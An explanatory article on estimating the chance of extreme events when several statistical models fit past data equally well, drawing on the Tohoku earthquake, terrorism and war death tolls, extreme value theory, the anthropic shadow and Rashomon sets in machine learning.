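# Tail risk when many models fit the past equally well

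## How models can agree about the past and disagree about catastrophe

Before 2011, Japan's official hazard map showed a magnitude of about 7.7 for the largest earthquake expected off the Tohoku coast. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck there. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and caused more than $300 billion in damage.

Tail risk is the risk of rare, extreme outcomes, which make up the tail of a probability distribution. As the Tohoku case illustrates, several models can match the past about equally well and still give very different chances of a disaster larger than any on record. This is called underdetermination: the available data are compatible with several models that differ about something unobserved. The problem is acute in extrapolation, the use of a fitted model outside the range of its data. Economists face it when they relate national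 income to temperature, and AI forecasters face it when they extend trends in the tasks that AI systems can do.

Seismologists describe earthquake sizes with the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. The rate must eventually fall faster than this at very large magnitudes, so a common version of the law multiplies the rate above magnitude $m$ by roughly $\exp(-10^{1.5(m-m_c)})$, where the "corner magnitude" $m_c$ marks the point at which the extra decline sets in. For the Tohoku area, Kagan and Jackson (2012), in *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence*, found a corner of 7.8 when they used only the area's earthquakes from 1977 to 2010, and 9.3 when they also used the motion of the tectonic plates. Over those 34 years the first value implies about 1.5 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more and the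 second about 2.2, a difference too small to detect in a single record. At magnitude 9, however, the corner of 7.8 cuts the rate by a factor of more than $10^{27}$, while the corner of 9.3 cuts it by less than a third.

### How statisticians measure fit

A probabilistic model gives a probability, or a probability density, to every possible outcome. Its likelihood is the probability it gave to the data that actually came in. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm, which for independent observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ is a simple sum:

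$$\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(z_t).$$

Fitting a model usually means choosing the parameters that maximize the likelihood. A high likelihood alone is a poor reason to prefer one model to another, because extra parameters let a model fit the same data more closely. In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous three, then fitted models using one to fifteen earlier values. Each added value reduced the error on the data used for fitting, but the error on new data was smallest with three.

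The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this with a charge of two for each of the model's $k$ parameters, and a lower score is better:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ell + 2k.$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) lets the charge grow with the number of observations:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ell + k\log n.$$

In large samples BIC therefore prefers smaller models than AIC does, as *What is in the model?* (2025) points out. Cross-validation works without a charge. The analyst keeps some data aside during fitting and scores the model on these held-out data. In the leave-one-out version, which *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) applies to probabilistic forecasts, each observation takes its turn outside:

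$$\mathrm{CV} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{-t}(z_t),$$

where $p_{-t}$ is the model fitted without $z_t$.

All of these scores are sums over outcomes that happened. Outcomes that never occurred affect them only because probabilities have to add up to one. Ding and colleagues define the ideal behind the scores, the best model, as the one with the smallest expected loss on new data from the same distribution as the old, so even under this ideal, an outcome with a true probability of one in a million gets a weight of one in a million.

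Suppose the right model gives a disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and a wrong model gives it 1 in 10,000. A century has about a 90% chance of passing without the disaster, and the wrong model's log-likelihood is then higher by 0.09. Averaged over possible histories, the right model's log-likelihood gains about 0.0014 a year on the wrong model's. At that rate, it takes about 700 years to build a lead of one, which is enough to offset AIC's penalty for a single extra parameter.

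Giving the tail more weight in the score helps less than one might hope. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a result about all proper scoring rules, which are the rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. If the true distribution $G$ is mixed with a heavier-tailed distribution $F$ to give $\lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$, the expected score of the mixture approaches the perfect score of $G$ as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. But for any $\lambda$ above zero, the far tail of the mixture has the same shape as the tail of $F$. So a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to perfect.

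The theorem proves that such near-ties exist, but not that every pair of candidate models is nearly tied. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical questions often concern high quantiles, which are less extreme than the limiting shape of the tail. The mixture's probability of exceeding any fixed threshold differs from the true probability by at most $\lambda$. However, the ratio of the two has no such limit, and a small absolute error can still be serious if the harm is large enough.

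### The set of nearly best models

Machine-learning researchers have a name for the collection of models that fit about as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took it in 2001 from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting and equally plausible accounts of one crime. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the usual definition. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ measured on the data and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

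$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

The analyst chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) uses the example of staying within 1% of the best model's accuracy, or $\epsilon = 0.01$. The class $\mathcal{F}$ can also be broad. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows it to mix linear functions, polynomials and step functions, which is useful for tail risk because the competing models often come from different families.

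Each model $f$ in the Rashomon set gives a chance of catastrophe, $p_f$. The range from the smallest to the largest $p_f$ measures how uncertain that chance remains given the data. The set's definition limits each model's loss but not its $p_f$, so a thousand models in one set could agree on $p_f$ while two models in another differ by a factor of a hundred. The size of the set is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the chance of catastrophe is.

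### Where the disagreement comes from

Parameter uncertainty arises when everyone accepts the form of the model but the data constrain one of its parameters poorly. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) gives an example from the whole zone between Japan and Kamchatka. The many small and moderate earthquakes there fix the slope of the size distribution at 0.61 ± 0.04, but only the few largest bear on the corner magnitude. The best estimate of the corner magnitude was 8.7, and its 95% confidence region started at about 8.2 and had no upper limit. Even the lower end was above the hazard map's figure, so a simple statistical test could have given some warning. The estimate from the smaller Tohoku area was much less stable, and one earthquake moved it from 7.8 to almost 11.

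Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and asked how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York had been. They removed that attack from the data and fitted three formulas to the attacks that killed at least ten people. All three can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Likelihood-ratio tests could not distinguish one of the formulas, a power law, from either of the other two (p-values of 0.78 and 0.44). They then put the 2001 attack back and forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021, assuming that attacks continued at their 2007 frequency.

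| Formula for the tail | Chance that one deadly attack kills 2,749 or more | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | Forecast for 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 9 in a million | 11% | 19% |
| Stretched exponential | 16 in a million | 19% | 31% |
| Power law | 27 in a million | 30% | 46% |

AIC and BIC would penalize the log-normal and the stretched exponential for having two parameters when the power law has one. That penalty depends only on the number of parameters and is unrelated to how deadly an attack can get. *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Clauset and Woodard, 2014) argues for the power law partly because it was the only one of the tail models with a published mechanism behind it. The fits are similarly close in finance. According to *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007), the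 best available tests could not distinguish a power law from a stretched exponential on financial returns, although the two predict different frequencies of very large losses.

The remaining source of disagreement is a process that has not yet operated in the record. Suppose $\theta$ describes the processes at work so far and $\varphi$ describes one that will start only under future conditions. The likelihood of the past record then depends only on $\theta$, so $\varphi$ is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of the available kind would determine its value. Clauset and Woodard assume that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same, but they say this is unlikely to hold in the long term. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, and a change in frequency alone moves the forecasts from 4–12% at 400 attacks a year to 64–94% at 10,000. A change in the kind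 of attack would be harder to account for, since chemical and biological attacks of every size are rare in the record.

More data would help in only some of these cases. Parikh distinguishes multiplicity caused by small samples, which shrinks as the sample grows, from multiplicity caused by unobserved variables, which persists however much data of the same type we collect. A longer record would eventually determine the corner magnitude or distinguish between the three formulas for terrorism, but we would have to live through the disasters to collect the decisive observations. Choosing between models of a process that has not started requires a different kind of evidence or a further assumption.

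### The philosophical problem and the practical one

Philosophers discussed underdetermination long before statisticians had the Rashomon set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two forms. The tail problem is an example of the "contrastive" form, in which a single body of evidence supports several rival theories. In the "holist" form, scientists can test hypotheses only in groups, so a failed prediction shows that the group contains an error but not where it is. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, made this argument about physics, and W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

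Nelson Goodman illustrated the contrastive problem in 1955 with the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date. Curve-fitting raises the same problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) that the data can still support a choice of curve, because Akaike's work, the source of AIC, gives an estimate of how accurately each form of curve will predict. This is a good answer for ordinary prediction but a much weaker one for catastrophe, because the estimate is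 an average over new data of the same kind as the old, which gives almost no weight to an earthquake of magnitude 9.

Whether evidence always underdetermines theory is disputed. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general thesis is little more than speculation built on an impoverished account of induction. The practical problem arises even if he is right, because it requires only what philosophers call transient underdetermination, in which theories fit the current evidence equally well. More data of the right kind would often distinguish between them.

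At Tohoku the useful evidence was plate motion. Geologists and geodesists can measure how fast two plates move past each other. Multiplying that speed by the length and width of the fault, the stiffness of the rock and the share of the motion that earthquakes release gives the total seismic moment per year that earthquakes must account for on average. The catalogue gives the number of moderate earthquakes, and the corner magnitude has to be high enough for earthquakes of all sizes to add up to that total. Kagan and Jackson got 9.3 with this method both before and after the 2011 earthquake. The method is imprecise. Doubling or halving one of the inputs moves the corner magnitude by about 0.6. Estimates for the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, have ranged from 8.5 to 9.7, but all of them are well above 7.7.

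One part of the philosophers' worry does apply to Rashomon sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well as the ones they accepted. A Rashomon set likewise contains only models from a class that somebody has written down, so the true range of $p_f$ may be wider than the computed one.

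### Why the tail matters to decisions

A standard way to compare risks is by expected loss, which adds up the harm $h_i$ of each possible outcome weighted by its probability $p_i$:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i h_i.$$

A rare outcome can dominate this sum if harm grows faster than probability falls. Kagan and Jackson think this is true of earthquakes, with long-term expected losses peaking at magnitudes 8 to 9. They estimate that a magnitude-9 earthquake occurs off Tohoku about every 350 years. If each one causes $300 billion in damage, the expected loss is roughly $860 million a year, which would justify substantial spending on sea walls and evacuation routes. If the corner magnitude is 7.8, the expected loss from such earthquakes is effectively zero. Overestimating the largest earthquake is also harmful, because it diverts money from other uses.

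The terrorism forecasts differ less, by a factor of about two and a half. Multiplying each by 2,749 deaths gives at least 530 expected deaths over the decade under the log-normal and at least 1,270 under the power law. A precaution that costs more than its expected benefit under the log-normal, but less than its expected benefit under the power law, would be worth taking only if the power law is right.

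When the tail is heavy, the expected number of deaths can become unstable. Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law in which the density of attacks with $y$ deaths falls as $y^{-2.4}$. Under that law, only about 1 in 2,600 of the attacks that kill ten or more people is as deadly as the September 11 attacks, yet attacks of that scale account for about 11% of the expected deaths from the whole group. For international attacks alone the exponent was 1.93, and any exponent of 2 or below makes the expected number of deaths per attack infinite. The true expectation is finite, because an attack can't kill more people than exist, but its value then depends on where the tail stops, and no recorded attack comes anywhere near that point.

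## Estimating the chance of extreme events from historical records

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics concerned with the largest observations in a data set. Hydrologists use it to estimate the risk of floods, and insurers use it to price large claims. Its central theorem shows that the tails of many distributions approach a single family of curves. An analyst who fits this family doesn't have to choose explicitly between a log-normal and a power law, but in practice still makes a similar choice when deciding where the tail begins and estimating the number that determines its shape.

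### From a threshold to a tail

The analyst picks a threshold $u$, discards every observation below it, and notes how far each remaining observation exceeds it. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, for a large class of distributions, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as $u$ rises. The chance that an excess is larger than $x$ is then approximately

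$$S(x) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The parameter $\sigma$ is the scale, in the units of the data, and $\xi$ is the shape. Maximum likelihood gives estimates of both. Multiplying $S(x)$ by the share of observations above $u$ gives the chance that a new observation exceeds $u + x$.

When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $\exp(-x/\sigma)$, an exponential tail. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like the power law $x^{-1/\xi}$ for large $x$. The variance is infinite once $\xi$ reaches 0.5, and the mean is infinite once it reaches 1. When $\xi$ is negative, no excess can be larger than $\sigma/|\xi|$.

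The theorem describes a limit, and Lam and Mottet (2015) point out in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* that there is no general result for how high the threshold must be. A low threshold includes ordinary events that do not follow the tail's shape, while a high one leaves too few events to fit. Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold above which the estimates stabilise. If the excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution, raising the threshold further changes $\sigma$ but not $\xi$.

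Suppose an analyst has 100 excesses and the best estimates are $\sigma = 1$ and $\xi = 0$. The standard error of $\xi$ is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1. Values of $-0.1$ and $0.1$ are therefore each one standard error away, and moving to either lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.5. Keeping $\sigma$ at 1 gives:

| Shape $\xi$ | Typical (median) largest of 100 excesses | Chance that an excess is larger than 15.12 |
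|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | None, because excesses cannot exceed 10 |

More data reduces the uncertainty slowly. With 10,000 excesses the standard error falls to 0.01, but values one standard error either side of zero still give probabilities from 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 13 million.

The errors also do not cancel out. If the three values of $\xi$ in the table are equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 30,000, and nearly all of it comes from $\xi = 0.1$. Taleb and Cirillo (2019) work through a similar case in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, starting from a normal distribution. They let the estimated standard deviation be 10% too high or too low, let that error be uncertain by 10% in turn, and continue for five layers. A value five standard deviations above the mean is then 146 times as likely as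 under the plain normal distribution.

### Attacks as large as 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard also used a threshold, ten deaths, but fitted other formulas above it. With 9/11 removed, the deadliest attack in the data was the truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. Every estimate for an attack as large as 9/11 therefore extrapolates to more than five times the largest death toll used in the fitting.

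They chose the threshold by fitting a power law above each candidate value and measuring the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A threshold of ten deaths gave the smallest gap and left 994 attacks. To test how much the estimate depended on the threshold, they drew 10,000 new data sets from the original with replacement (the bootstrap) and chose the threshold afresh for each. In about 15% of these data sets, the threshold was four or five deaths and the tail was heavier. The power law's estimate for 1968–2007 rose from 30% to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Data from a second source, the Global Terrorism Database, gave an estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 3% when the algorithm chose the threshold and 22.5% when they fixed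 it at ten.

Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. The journal printed six replies in 2013, each under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks, again without 9/11, and raised the threshold:

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Estimated $\xi$ (90% interval) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack (90% interval) |
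|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 8.9% (3.1% to 18.3%) |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 1% (0 to 7.1%) |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | 0% (0 to 0.2%) |

Reich and Porter thought ten deaths was too low a threshold for this distribution, and they doubted that 853 attacks were comparable to 9/11. They compared the problem to estimating extreme rainfall in the southern United States, most of which comes from tropical storms, so data on ordinary thunderstorms are a questionable guide.

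Mohler (2013) found a similar sensitivity in attacks with explosives. A single power law gave a 37% chance of a 9/11-sized bombing, but a power law that becomes steeper at 80 deaths gave about 4%. He traced the difference to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method, which gives almost no weight to misfit among the 40 or 50 deadliest attacks when the threshold is low. He also calculated that, under the power law, the deadliest attack in a record of this length would have a 1% chance of killing more than about 37,000 people, and he asked whether knives or firearms could do that. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered Pareto distribution, which seismologists use for earthquakes, with the same kind of exponential cut-off as the corner magnitude off Tohoku. He thought 9/11 might be an outlier under this distribution after all.

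The intervals also drew criticism. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) simulated data with a known chance of catastrophe and checked how often the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained it. The intervals did so about 90% of the time, as they should, in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

Other discussants doubted that one distribution could describe forty years of terrorism. Gill (2013) pointed to the decline of home-grown terrorism in Western Europe and its rise in India, and noted that the databases mostly leave out cancelled or foiled attacks. White (2013) gave the example of American presidential assassinations. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from the previous forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

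In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard accepted that the more flexible models might also fit reasonably well, but warned that such models are prone to overfitting when a high threshold leaves few attacks to fit. Ordinary model comparison does not show which model is better, because changing the threshold changes the data set as well as the model. Clauset and Woodard saw no clear statistical way to reconcile the conflicting estimates, and in the original paper they had declined to average them.

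The warning about overfitting is fair, since 33 attacks are very few and the interval for $\xi$ at that threshold includes both bounded and heavy tails. But the power law's stability as the threshold changes is only weak evidence for it, because a formula with one parameter is inflexible. The best argument for a heavy tail is 9/11, which all these fits leave out. It was at least 150 times as likely under the power law as under the generalised Pareto fit to attacks above 100 deaths. That comparison assumes that 9/11 came from the same process as the other attacks. If it did not, bombings and shootings are a poor guide to the chance of another such attack, whichever formula fits them.

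### Whether large wars have become rarer

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds has declined. Part of his case is the "long peace", the near-disappearance since 1945 of wars between great powers and between developed countries. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb replied that the long peace was a statistical illusion.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that had each killed more than 3,000 people. Above 25,000 deaths, where 331 conflicts remain, they estimated $\xi$ at 1.5 with a standard error of 0.12. As with international terrorism, the fit implies an infinite mean, although the true mean must be finite. So they rescaled every death toll to the world population of 2015, $H$ = 7.2 billion, and stretched the scale with the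 function

$$\varphi(y) = L - H\log\frac{H-y}{H-L},$$

where $L$ is the threshold. For most wars $\varphi(y)$ is almost the same as $y$, but it runs off to infinity as $y$ approaches $H$. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values and converted the result back, so that no probability lay above $H$. For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, the mean came out at about 37 million deaths, compared with an average of 18 million in the record.

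The difference comes largely from wars bigger than any that have happened. The deadliest conflict relative to world population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of humanity. The estimate therefore depends on the fitted distribution holding for wars that kill anywhere from 19% of humanity to everyone.

Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths had begun 93 years apart on average, with a mean absolute deviation of 114 years. Sixty years without one is therefore weak evidence that such conflicts have become rarer. In their abstract, they describe their results as at variance with the long peace, but the waiting times support only their later statement that the data favour neither side.

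Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reached a similar result with better data over a shorter period. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, and called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, the threshold for the top quarter. There were ten large wars from 1914 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record, so the distribution of sizes stayed the same over time. Of these simulated histories, 62% had a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars.

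That figure counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. For a single 64-year period chosen in advance, the chance is about 15% if large wars arrive at random at the average rate of the whole record, which is still too high to rule out luck. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. If nothing has changed, his model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. He adds that the test can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

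Other methods do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues searched for breaks in the distribution of war sizes without assuming when they occurred, and found them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The result also depends on the measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports a fall in the risk of death in battle from 1947, but no decline in the raw sizes of wars. Pinker prefers deaths relative to population, which approximate the danger to an individual. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that dividing by it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent.

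The death tolls themselves are uncertain. Fagan and colleagues give the example of the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China. A common estimate is 20 million dead, but the Correlates of War database lists about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the later phase of the rebellion.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to an early version of Taleb's criticism, Pinker went beyond the death tolls and cited the near-disappearance of territorial conquest, shorter military service, and falling military spending as a share of national income. Like the use of plate motion at Tohoku, this brings in evidence about the process behind the disasters. The connection is much looser, though, because no formula converts shorter military service into a rate of wars. Some of the trends have since reversed, most obviously with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Pinker also accepted that war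 could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. The historical record is little help in assessing the second change, because it contains no nuclear war between great powers.

### Bounds that assume no formula

Lam and Mottet try to avoid choosing a formula. They assume only that the probability density is convex beyond some point $a$, so it falls more and more gently, with no bumps. All the common tail formulas have this property far enough out. The data below $a$ supply three numbers: the height $\eta$ of the density at $a$, its downward slope $\nu$ there, and the total probability $\beta$ beyond $a$. The method then searches all convex tails consistent with these numbers for the one that maximizes the quantity of interest.

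There are infinitely many such tails, but Lam and Mottet make the search for the worst one manageable by proving that it takes one of two forms. Either it has at most three straight segments and ends at a finite point, or it is the limit of a sequence of such tails in which the last segment grows ever longer and flatter.

For the chance of exceeding a distant level, one can work out the worst case by hand. The density drops from $\eta$ in a straight line, which uses up a triangle of area $\eta^2/(2\nu)$. The rest of the probability goes into a segment so long and flat that almost all of it lies beyond any level one cares to name. The upper bound is therefore

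$$\beta - \frac{\eta^2}{2\nu}.$$

If the density near $a$ looks exponential, this worst-case chance equals $\beta/2$, no matter how high the level is. In the earlier example with $\xi = 0$, the worst-case chance that an excess is larger than 15.12 is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 3.7 million.

Such bounds are more useful when something caps the harm. Lam and Mottet use 2,156 Danish fire losses to bound the price of a reinsurance contract that covers the part of a loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only seven fires cost more than 50 million, but the contract never pays more than 150 million, so even a very long tail has a limited effect on its price. They recommend the method for small samples and acknowledge that it can be too pessimistic. If harm keeps growing with the size of a catastrophe, the bound shows little more than that the data cannot rule out disaster.

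### Counting past catastrophes

A cruder approach is to count past events. Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to severity, so events that killed at least 10% had a rate of about 0.2% a year. Other studies estimate the frequency of pandemics specifically.

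Old records are incomplete. In Steinhardt's data, the rate of catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He attributes much of this to better reporting. Missing events would make the true rate higher than the counted one, although the decline in famines since 1960 suggests the present rate may be lower.

Extending the same proportion to the death of everyone gives a yearly chance of about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The chance cannot have been that high for most of human history, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long at this rate is about 4 in a billion billion. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this kind of argument to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes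 is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

### Records that only survivors can keep

There is an objection to learning from survival. No record can contain an event that would have ended record-keeping, so anyone who looks back will find a past without extinction, however dangerous that past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. Let $P$ be the chance that a certain kind of catastrophe occurred in some period, and $Q$ the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

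$$\frac{PQ}{PQ + 1 - P}.$$

If $P$ is one half and $Q$ is one tenth, only 9% of surviving histories include the catastrophe. People who used that frequency as their estimate of $P$ would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five. The effect disappears as $Q$ approaches 1, so it hardly matters for terrorist attacks or for wars like those in the databases, but it does matter for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions large enough to threaten the species.

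Critics reply that the calculation starts from a known $P$, whereas the practical problem is to infer $P$. Suppose a catastrophe that would have killed everyone had either a 1% or a 50% chance of happening. On the anthropic-shadow view, a clean record is uninformative because every living observer has one in either case. The critics answer that people were nearly twice as likely to survive if the chance was 1%, so their survival is evidence for the lower chance. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad supports them. A prisoner who finds that every marksman has missed has good reason to suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have lived to observe a hit. Christopher King made a related argument in the 2023 essay *Anthropically Blind*, that a person who ignores survival as evidence will disagree with the plans they would have made beforehand.

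The critics' case is strongest for dangers that began within living memory. People alive in 1945 could have estimated the probability of getting through the next eighty years without nuclear war, then revised their estimate of the danger in the ordinary way as those years passed. For dangers older than humanity, whether the critics are right depends on how to reason about one's own existence, which philosophers still dispute. The Moon's craters avoid this dispute for large impacts near the Earth, because they record them whether or not anyone survived, but there is no similar record for wars or engineered diseases.

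## Rashomon sets in machine learning

The disputes over terrorism and war concerned a few formulas and fewer than a thousand extreme events. Machine learning usually has far more data, but it also searches far more models, so several models often fit almost equally well there too. When Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, he was mainly concerned with explanation. As Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) recount in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, he asked how anyone could tell which explanation was correct if several models fit the data equally well but explained them differently.

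In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used seven methods, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, to predict which borrowers would default. Each model was right in 70% to 74% of test cases. They then scrambled the data on how much of their revolving credit borrowers had used. This raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% but made no difference to an additive risk model, although these were the two most accurate of the seven.

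### Why so many models fit

Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural. The statistical causes are small samples and noise. Noise makes a model's training score a less reliable guide to its score on new data, so analysts switch to simpler classes of model to avoid overfitting. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models tends to score close to the best.

Like the unobserved variables discussed earlier, the shape of the loss function is a structural cause of multiplicity, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. A neural network's loss has many separate minima, most of them about equally low. Some differ only in the order of the neurons, which does not affect the output, and a layer of just ten neurons can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. But other minima correspond to networks that compute different things.

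Procedural causes are the analyst's choices, such as the starting weights, the search algorithm and when to stop training. More computation or a broader class of models could in principle remove this kind of multiplicity. In practice the causes overlap. A random seed determines which network a training run produces, but networks from different seeds can differ under new conditions only because the training data do not constrain them there.

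### Listing the models

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that finds every near-optimal decision tree for a data set. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a prediction to each endpoint, or leaf. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees are possible.

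TreeFARMS scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every leaf, and it sets a cutoff slightly above the best score. It builds trees piece by piece, and for each unfinished tree it calculates the score the tree would get if every undecided branch classified its cases correctly. If that score is above the cutoff, the program discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it. Suppose the best score is 0.30 and the cutoff is 5% higher, at 0.315. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an unfinished tree that has four leaves and already misclassifies 28% of the cases can score no better than 0.32, so the program discards it.

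The sets can still be enormous. For COMPAS, a widely studied data set on reoffending in the United States, a tolerance of 15% gave $10^{12}$ trees. TreeFARMS stores subtrees with the same score together, so it can draw random samples from a set too large to hold in memory.

Nobody can list all the good neural networks in this way. Instead, researchers usually retrain a network many times with different random seeds and keep the versions that perform about equally well. Dropout sampling takes less computation. It starts from one trained network, switches off randomly chosen units, and keeps the variants whose loss stays within the tolerance. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents the first method for approximating the set in computer vision. Samples like these contain only part of the Rashomon set, so their range of predictions can be narrower than the full range but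 never wider.

### Measuring disagreement

Marx and colleagues start from a baseline classifier $h_0$, usually the most accurate one, and compare it with every other classifier $h$ in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one of these classifiers gives a different prediction from the baseline:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

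Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the analyst replaced the baseline with a single competitor:

$$\delta = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Their small example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, and four different ones tie for best with 75% accuracy:

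| Group | True outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Any two of the classifiers differ on two groups, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every group gets a different prediction from at least one competitor, so the ambiguity is 100%. Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% on the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point in accuracy.

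When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a case, one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most $2R + \epsilon$, where $R$ is the baseline's error rate. This bound is small for accurate models, but it offers little reassurance when the event is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is a disaster. A model that never predicts disaster has an error rate of 0.01%, and so does a model that catches every disaster and raises one false alarm for each. The two models disagree on only 0.02% of cases, but those cases include all the disasters.

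For models that output probabilities, the natural measure is the range between the lowest and highest probabilities that competing models assign to a case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that these ranges can be wide, and that the data set with the highest ambiguity did not have the highest discrepancy.

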